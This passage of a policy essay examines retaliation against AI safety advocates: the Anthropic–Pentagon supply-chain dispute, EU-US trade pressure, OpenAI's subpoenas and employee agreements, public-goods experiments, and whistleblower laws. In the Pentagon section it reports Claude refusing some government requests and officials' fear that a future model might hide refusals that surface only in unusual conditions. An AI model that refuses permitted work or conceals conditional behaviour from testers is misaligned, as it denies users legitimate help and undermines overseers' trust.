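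The EU fined Google €890 million four days before the Omnibus took effect. This suggests that American pressure was not the main reason for the EU's concessions, since pressure should have produced the largest concessions where American companies had the most to lose. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 European leaders were still open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax. Threats may still have affected the timing of individual decisions. *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued in 2025 for postponing an antitrust fine on Google.

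The Commission's internal records could show which explanation mattered most. If officials drafted the delay before the September threat and cited missing standards, American pressure probably had little to do with it. If the draft appeared soon after a meeting with American negotiators, pressure would look more important. If the standards bodies finish well before December 2027, whether the Commission keeps the later date will also be evidence. It would have less reason to keep that date if it had acted only because standards were missing, though companies would still need time to adapt.

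### Pressure on American states

Congress considered a ten-year block on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) then directed the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The department set up the task force in January 2026. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

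An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. It could argue, as the order suggests, that states are interfering with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it refused to strike down California's rules on pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of the affected farms were outside California, but the court held that this did not by itself make the law invalid.

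Earlier rulings also limit the use of federal money to influence states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that threatening to withdraw all of a state's Medicaid money, which pays for poor people's health care, was coercive. Conditions must also be clear and related to the grant's purpose. Congress created the broadband programme to connect homes to the internet and attached no condition about AI laws, so the administration has a weaker case than Congress had in *Dole*.

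New York's governor still signed Bores's RAISE Act just over a week after the order. But a legislator in a state that depends more on federal grants might drop a bill before any court hears the case. Election spending could likewise discourage legislators from pursuing a bill, even if it doesn't defeat the bill's sponsor.

### Antisocial punishment or counter-punishment?

The American government sees the European rules as an attack. Trump has said that digital taxes and market regulations are "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reports Greer's argument that the EU promised fair treatment of American digital companies in the 2025 trade deal. On this view, the EU imposed the first penalty and American tariffs would be counter-punishment.

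The timing supports this, since the threats of September 2025 and July 2026 came within a day of fines on Google. The charge of discrimination is partly right, since five of the seven companies the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act are American. The other two are a Dutch company and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, so Trump's claim that the rules give China's largest technology companies "a complete pass" is wrong. The American companies may also be on the list because they run the largest platforms in Europe.

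Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Act. The Act applies to any company whose models or systems reach users in the EU, and American companies are the leading suppliers. This weakens the case that the EU meets the first condition of the four-part test, that the target bears a cost or limit that benefits others. European companies must follow the rules too, and safer general-purpose models would protect people everywhere. But much of the cost falls on American companies, and the rules for high-risk systems mainly protect Europeans. The second condition is uncertain for the same reason. The American government has accepted no equivalent limit, but the companies it is defending may bear more of the cost than European ones.

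The third condition requires the punisher to lose something, and a government loses little by making a threat unless it carries it out. Suppose Americans buy 100 million bottles of French wine a year at $10 each, and the exporters make $3 profit on each bottle. For every $1 the price rises, Americans buy 10 million fewer bottles. The American government then adds a tariff of $2 a bottle.

| | Exporters keep their price | Exporters cut their price by $1 |
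|---|---|---|
| Price to American buyers | $12 | $11 |
| Bottles imported | 80 million | 90 million |
| Loss to American buyers | $180 million | $95 million |
| Tariff revenue | $160 million | $180 million |
| Net result for the United States | −$20 million | +$85 million |
| Lost profit for exporters | $60 million | $120 million |

If exporters keep their price, K is $20 million and P is $60 million. If they cut it, K is negative and the United States profits from the punishment. The first column is closer to what happened in 2018. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) found that American buyers bore nearly the full cost of that year's tariffs. So a real tariff would probably meet the third condition, although the officials who impose it don't pay for it themselves.

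A government might impose even a costly tariff in the hope of a later gain. Trump predicted that the EU would reverse its penalties entirely, which would save American companies billions. Such a tariff is closer to bargaining than to Felix's fine on Ruth.

The European cases fail the fourth condition most clearly, because the reported penalties and threats weren't aimed at the AI Act. The two governments also have other disputes. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) traces much of the distrust among European officials to the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, and finds the two sides gradually moving closer on AI governance. A better test would be a Commission fine on an American developer under the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales for advanced models. If the United States then imposed a tariff and cited that fine, the link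 to AI rules would be clear, but the tariff would also be counter-punishment.

The federal campaign against the states meets the fourth condition much more easily, because Trump's order singles out their AI laws. It less clearly meets the third. The federal government saves money when it withholds a grant, so K may be zero or less, unless voters blame the president for the broadband connections their state didn't get. A lawsuit costs the Justice Department money, but its purpose is to remove the law. A state that lost would have to give up its limit, but it wouldn't necessarily be penalized further for having adopted it.

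## What happens to companies and people who insist on safety limits?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The US government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Parts of that response come closer to antisocial punishment than the spending against Bores or the threats against the EU. The treatment of individual employees and advocates is harder to judge, because the companies involved usually had another plausible reason for it.

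### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin gives the most detailed history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

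That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated how much AI could find out about Americans when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

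Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The company's lawyer told judges that the government usually keeps this label for companies from countries it sees as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court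 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The laws are similar, but the second is broader.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
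| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The main evidence was a four-page Pentagon justification in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

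Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. The ruling did not affect the second designation, and in early September Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the supply chain risk designation harmed the company. But he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. His argument, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the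 Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon acted only when the talks failed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate deception, not openly stated contract restrictions, so she did not address the free speech question.

The timing doesn't settle the dispute between the two courts, because Amodei both refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon in his statement of 26 February. The January essay is good evidence that criticism alone didn't provoke the government, but Michael's complaints about the press are good evidence that criticism made the penalty worse. A company that refused the same term in private would make a useful comparison, but there doesn't seem to be one.

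On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

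### The Pentagon's security argument

The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a tool whose supplier decides which lawful orders it will carry out. Suppose drones are approaching a ship and the crew wants Claude to aim and fire the guns by itself, because no person could react fast enough. The crew would need an exception to Anthropic's terms. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get one. The ship might be hit before anybody answered.

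Besides setting limits in its contracts, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas noted that such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Anthropic says it has no remote switch for a model the military has already installed. But AI improves quickly, so the Pentagon would soon want the next version, which Anthropic would also train. Government lawyers told the California court that the company could secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral views, even if it had signed the contract the Pentagon wanted.

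In January, an Anthropic executive made officials more suspicious by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether the software might stop working, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than examine each contractor's uses of Claude.

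Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He writes that a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but that company control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic has answers to some of these criticisms. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the January operation. Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies test each new version before the military uses it. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

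The Pentagon's most persuasive argument is its worry about future versions of Claude, since tests may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons and command systems, but it doesn't explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company making parts for the navy couldn't use it to answer customers' emails. The government later retreated on this point. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* records that the Justice Department told the court contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. According to Lawfare's notes on a later hearing, a government lawyer said Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement measures in the law.

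### What it cost Anthropic and what rivals did

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The best evidence in the California case was Anthropic's forecast that the full set of penalties would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from Pentagon-related clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made the forecast while asking a court for help, and Lin's order of 26 March soon blocked most of the penalties.

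Losses traceable to particular customers are smaller. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. This ended an agreement worth at most $200 million. One business partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, but Lin doesn't say how many left. In April the D.C. Circuit described the likely damage as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted by MeriTalk.

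When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn, it warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned of "political backlash" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). The same list of risks includes human extinction (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). Companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so these warnings don't measure actual losses.

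OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement still protected against domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff in a memo, later leaked, that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". By taking the work, OpenAI was competing with Anthropic rather than punishing it.

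Many people in the industry took Anthropic's side. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court, as did several technology trade associations. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic there, and only one, Thayer's, supported the Pentagon. CCIA, one of the trade associations, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The associations had their own reasons to support Anthropic, because their members also sell to the government and could face the same treatment.

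Anthropic kept both limits. It had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use, but it did so in negotiations before the Pentagon mentioned any penalty.

### Was it antisocial punishment?

Anthropic gave up military business to keep its limits, and the limit on surveillance protects Americans who gave up nothing for it. The benefit of the limit on weapons is more disputed. Anthropic thinks it prevents fatal mistakes, while Hegseth thinks it puts soldiers at risk. But the surveillance limit alone is enough for the case to meet the first condition.

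It probably meets the second too. The Pentagon refused the limits, though accepting them would have placed part of the burden on it. The same problem arose with Bores, whose law would have created work for the companies that attacked him. But Anthropic restricted only its own product and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Hegseth could have avoided the limits without harming anyone.

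The two courts disagree about the Constitution, but both of their explanations satisfy the fourth condition. Katsas's explanation is that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic kept a safety limit, and Lin's is that it acted because Anthropic defended that limit in public. The condition would fail only if officials acted for some unrelated reason. Amodei suggested one in his leaked memo, that Anthropic had not supported Trump, and the president did call it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". But the company's politics had not prevented the July 2025 contract.

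Whether the third condition is met depends on the part of the response. The Pentagon is acting as an ordinary customer when it stops buying a product it doesn't want, and Lin agreed that it may choose its suppliers freely. The part still in force, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them, has at least a plausible security purpose. The government-wide ban and the attempted boycott by contractors fit the condition much better. They deprived civilian agencies and military suppliers of a tool that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities", and they did little to make weapons more dependable.

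The government might still have expected to gain from the ban and the boycott. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument about American companies in general, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the penalty leads every other supplier to accept any lawful use, the Pentagon may consider that worth losing Claude. The value of that obedience is unknown. The ban and the boycott therefore meet three of the conditions fairly clearly, but they meet the remaining one, the third, only if deterrence was worth less to the government than the tools it gave up.

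Of the motives researchers have proposed, enforcing conformity best fits the timing. Hegseth left Anthropic's limits alone until he made it his policy to have the same clause in every AI contract. Resentment fits his language, such as "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling", but resentment of the limits themselves should have appeared during the two years when the Pentagon praised Anthropic's work under them. Revenge for public criticism may explain why the penalty went so far beyond cancelling a contract.

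### OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised the company's restructuring away from its nonprofit origins. OpenAI was defending itself that year against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop the restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and people who aren't part of a lawsuit can receive one.

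One of them was the advocacy group Encode. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home at dinnertime. The subpoena covered his private messages about SB 53, a California safety law that Encode supported and that had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI demanded records of his contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring.

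Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit by filing a brief supporting Musk. OpenAI wanted to know who was paying its critics and whether Musk was behind them. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

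OpenAI's choice of targets supports its explanation more than its questions do. It also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, and Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses. Neither works mainly on AI safety, but both had opposed the restructuring. A company trying to punish supporters of SB 53 would have chosen different targets. But OpenAI did not need to ask Calvin about SB 53 to find out whether Musk was paying him.

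The case does not clearly pass the four-part test. The groups had to spend time and money on lawyers. OpenAI also had to pay its lawyers, but it could hope to win a lawsuit in return. If OpenAI wanted to hurt Encode for its brief, the motive was revenge, which makes the subpoena closer to counter-punishment than to antisocial punishment. The subpoena would look more like punishment for a safety limit if OpenAI had also subpoenaed groups that supported SB 53 but had never mentioned the restructuring.

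### Employees who were dismissed or silenced

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted the company to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

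This was a serious threat, but it fails the fourth condition because OpenAI did not aim it at people with safety concerns. OpenAI asked other departing employees to sign too, although the rule was hardest on people with something critical to say. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, Anthropic said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

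Dismissals are hard to classify because the employer and the employee usually give different reasons. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless planning document on safety with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was a memo he had sent to board members about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. His account would be stronger if other employees had shared similar documents without complaining about security and had kept their jobs.

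Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, and she set conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it fired her. Google also said the paper ignored relevant research, so her managers may have objected to its quality rather than its warnings.

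A resignation is even weaker evidence of retaliation. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". This shows that he disagreed with the company's priorities, but it would be a case of retaliation only if OpenAI had harmed him for saying so.

### Insults, threats and violence

People who argue for AI safety often face attacks on their motives. The investor Marc Andreessen, later one of the main funders of the campaign against Bores, wrote in 2023 that some supporters of AI rules were sincere believers and others stood to profit from regulation. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* the same year, he listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names used for a campaign against technology, though he said his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people.

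Andreessen's remarks are criticism. He gave up almost nothing to publish them, the people he criticised could answer him, and he may be right about some of them. Criticism becomes punishment when someone uses money, authority or force to make the target worse off. Trump did both in his post about Anthropic, insulting its staff as "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordering every agency to stop using Claude.

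Some opponents of AI companies have used threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay in their offices after a threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, and prosecutors linked the attack to his fear of AI.

These attacks don't meet the four-part test, because the attackers targeted people for building AI, not for limiting it. If an attacker thinks an AI company's staff are endangering everyone, the attack is closer to prosocial punishment, though it is still just as criminal. Such attacks also harm people who may be working on safety inside the company.

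### Why retaliation looks more common than it is

Journalists report cases where a company fired a researcher after she complained about safety, but rarely cases where a researcher complained and nothing happened. Suppose 200 employees of AI companies raise a safety concern and their employers punish 10 of them. If the press covers eight of those 10 cases and only two of the other 190, 80% of the reported cases will involve retaliation, although the true rate is 5%.

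Almost nobody noticed that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years without any penalty. This became widely known only because judges in its dispute needed a history of the relationship. Similarly, politicians who supported AI safety laws and faced no attack ads received much less attention than Bores.

Some retaliation stays hidden. A threat that works leaves little evidence, because a supplier that quietly drops a limit has no reason to tell anyone. Employees who sign confidentiality agreements can't describe how their employer treated them, and OpenAI's old agreement even stopped signers from saying it existed. The known cases therefore can't show how often retaliation happens, and they probably overrepresent targets who refused to give in and could afford a lawyer.

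Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing a group before they know what happened to its members, so that they also count people who faced no retaliation. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the California case, warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Researchers could follow their jobs and promotions for several years and compare them with colleagues of similar rank who didn't sign. The group is too small to reveal a slight effect, though, and people who expected retaliation may have decided not to sign.

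## What protects cooperators from retaliation?

When groups in a public goods game voted on whom their members could fine, they never allowed fines on high contributors. The laws that protect people and governments from retaliation over AI safety offer less protection, because they don't cover many of the most likely targets.

A retaliator who plans ahead weighs the cost of an attack (K), the damage it does (P) and the chance that the target gives in. Suppose a rival would gain $100 million if a careful company dropped its safety tests, and attacking the company costs $20 million. The attack is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of working. A measure that doubles K raises that threshold to 40%. Reducing P deters the rival less directly, by making the target less likely to give in. Reducing P matters more against an angry retaliator who wants the damage for its own sake.

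### Voting on who can be fined

Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009), in *Who to punish?*, let groups decide by majority vote whether their members could fine low contributors, high contributors, anyone or nobody. In 160 group votes, no group allowed high contributors to be fined. Even groups that had never tried unrestricted fines ruled them out, so they didn't have to suffer antisocial punishment first.

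Most groups were reluctant to allow any fines at first but eventually allowed them against low contributors. An earlier version of the study, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), reports that a minority never did. Ertan and colleagues report that groups allowing fines only on low contributors cooperated and earned about as much as any groups in the literature.

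A vote protects cooperators because one hostile player can no longer fine them alone. The table shows how much difference this could make in a randomly formed group of four if everyone who would fine a cooperator also voted to allow it. The shares are close to Bruhin and colleagues' estimates for the English-speaking cities, all 16 cities together, and the cities with the most indiscriminate punishers.

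| Share of players who would fine cooperators | Chance that at least one group member would | Chance that a randomly chosen judge would | Chance that at least three of the four would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 20% | 3% |
| 35% | 82% | 35% | 13% |
| 59% | 97% | 59% | 46% |

Even at 20%, about four of the 160 votes should have gone against cooperators if the votes were independent, but none did. They weren't independent, because the same groups voted several times. Still, some people who would fine a cooperator on impulse may not want a rule that allows it.

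Majority rule protects cooperators less where most people are hostile to them, and larger groups weaken it further in those places. Ertan and colleagues ran their experiment at an American university, and repeating it in Athens or Muscat would be a harder test.

### Choosing a group

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants play 30 rounds in populations of 12. In each round, everyone chose to join either a group with sanctions or a group without them. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend a token to give someone 1 token or take away 3. Only about a third chose that group at first, but by the end almost everyone had moved there and was contributing nearly everything.

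Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. They found the same result in five and a weaker version in the other two.

No rule in this experiment stopped players from fining cooperators. The freedom to leave probably protected them, because a group that fined its most generous members would have lost them and their contributions. Leaving reduces P because it ends the fines. A company can sometimes leave by finding other customers, but a state legislator can't move her bill elsewhere.

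### Secrecy and shared authority

Hiding who imposed a fine protects the person who imposed it. In the Rennes experiment, cooperation collapsed when players learned only who had fined them. But anonymity also protected the people who fined cooperators like Ruth in the 16-city study. Secrecy is therefore most useful when it covers someone who reports a danger but not the company or official who might punish her for it. Hilbe and Traulsen's model supports identifying those who retaliate, since antisocial punishment stayed rare when others knew who did it.

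Another option is to have a central authority decide fines instead of individuals. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (Fehr and Williams, 2018), people could move between groups with different systems of sanctions and agree on how much everyone should give. Antisocial punishment almost disappeared when elected judges decided the fines. Fehr and Williams think the agreed norm guided the judges, so judges might be less effective in groups without one.

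*Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* found that a single punisher can also be enough to keep others contributing. Making one person responsible for punishment also solves the second-order free-rider problem, because that person can't rely on anyone else to punish.

However, requiring agreement before punishment can reduce contributions. In *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, contributions were highest when individuals could punish on their own, lower when a majority had to agree and lowest when everyone had to. Groups often failed to agree, so both free riders and cooperators escaped punishment.

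Defectors also have a reason to capture a shared authority. If one judge decides every fine, a defector needs to win over only one person, and a hostile judge can do more harm than a hostile player. Capture also lowers K, because everyone pays for the authority and whoever controls it can spend that money. Such a takeover is possible in theory, as with the antisocial fund in Salahshour's model, but laboratory judges face little of this pressure because nobody spends large sums to get friendly judges elected.

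### Whistleblower laws in California and Europe

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger at work. California's SB 53 and the EU's whistleblowing directive differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff and others |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law and, for some employees, catastrophic dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
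| Going to the press | No explicit protection | Protection in limited cases, such as imminent danger |
| Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal | Largely the employer | The employer |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a suspected breach of the law, such as a false statement about a developer's safety plan. Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also be of a listed type, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping to make a biological weapon.

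Suppose an engineer reasonably believes that a model could kill 40 people. If her employer has broken no law, SB 53 doesn't protect her for reporting the danger, but New York's general whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to even one person.

SB 53 raises K mainly by letting employees who suffer retaliation sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. The state can fine the employer only $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue). Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. This makes the employees who report harder to identify, but LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying.

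Contractors have no such protection. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists the removal of contractors from its coverage among the changes. The omission is serious because developers often hire outsiders to test their models for dangers.

The EU directive protects far more people. According to Koivula and Koch's guide, it even covers relatives and colleagues who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, has applied this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Whistleblowers can go to their employer or straight to the authorities. They can go public if neither responds properly, or immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

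The directive protects a narrower range of reports than SB 53. It requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken EU law, whereas SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so nobody can yet report a breach of them. The directive also excludes some defence and security matters, and it is unclear whether it covers dangers from a model that a company uses only internally.

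Whistleblowers also need somewhere to send their reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several countries had still not appointed the authorities they need to supervise some AI systems. The Commission's AI Office has its own reporting tool and aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

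### The gap in American federal law

Congress had passed no whistleblower law specifically for AI by August 2026, and there is no sign that it has since. The main proposal is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bill would protect warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill, and their version includes contractors.

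Other bills would help some AI workers without being written for them:

- **Federal contractors.** The Senate passed S. 4631, whose text appears on congress.wiki (2026), in May. It would protect a contractor's staff even when a federal official orders the retaliation. The House debated it on 30 November but postponed the vote, Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports.
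- **Companies under the Federal Trade Commission.** A bipartisan bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at these companies was introduced in October, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

Proving the reason for a dismissal would still be difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the firing.

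AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), written by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. This would help employees whose managers hide their motives, but it would also help someone who expects to be fired for poor work and files a report first. AIWI also wants to stop employers from using a worker's visa status against her, since losing a job can mean having to leave the country. That would reduce P for some of the workers whom retaliation would hurt most.

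None of these laws would have done much to protect Bores, Nathan Calvin or Anthropic, because whistleblower laws cover people who report problems at their own workplace. Rivals, donors and governments can still retaliate against everyone else.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

A government under foreign pressure can threaten to retaliate in turn. The EU created a procedure for this in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It applies when another country uses trade or investment measures, or threatens them, to force the EU or one of its members to change a policy. The law firms behind Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) and Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* describe these steps:

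1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, on its own initiative or at a member state's request, for up to four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the member states to confirm the finding. At least 15 of the 27 must agree, and they must represent 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to end the coercion through talks, mediation or an international body such as the World Trade Organization.
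4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, unless enough member states object.

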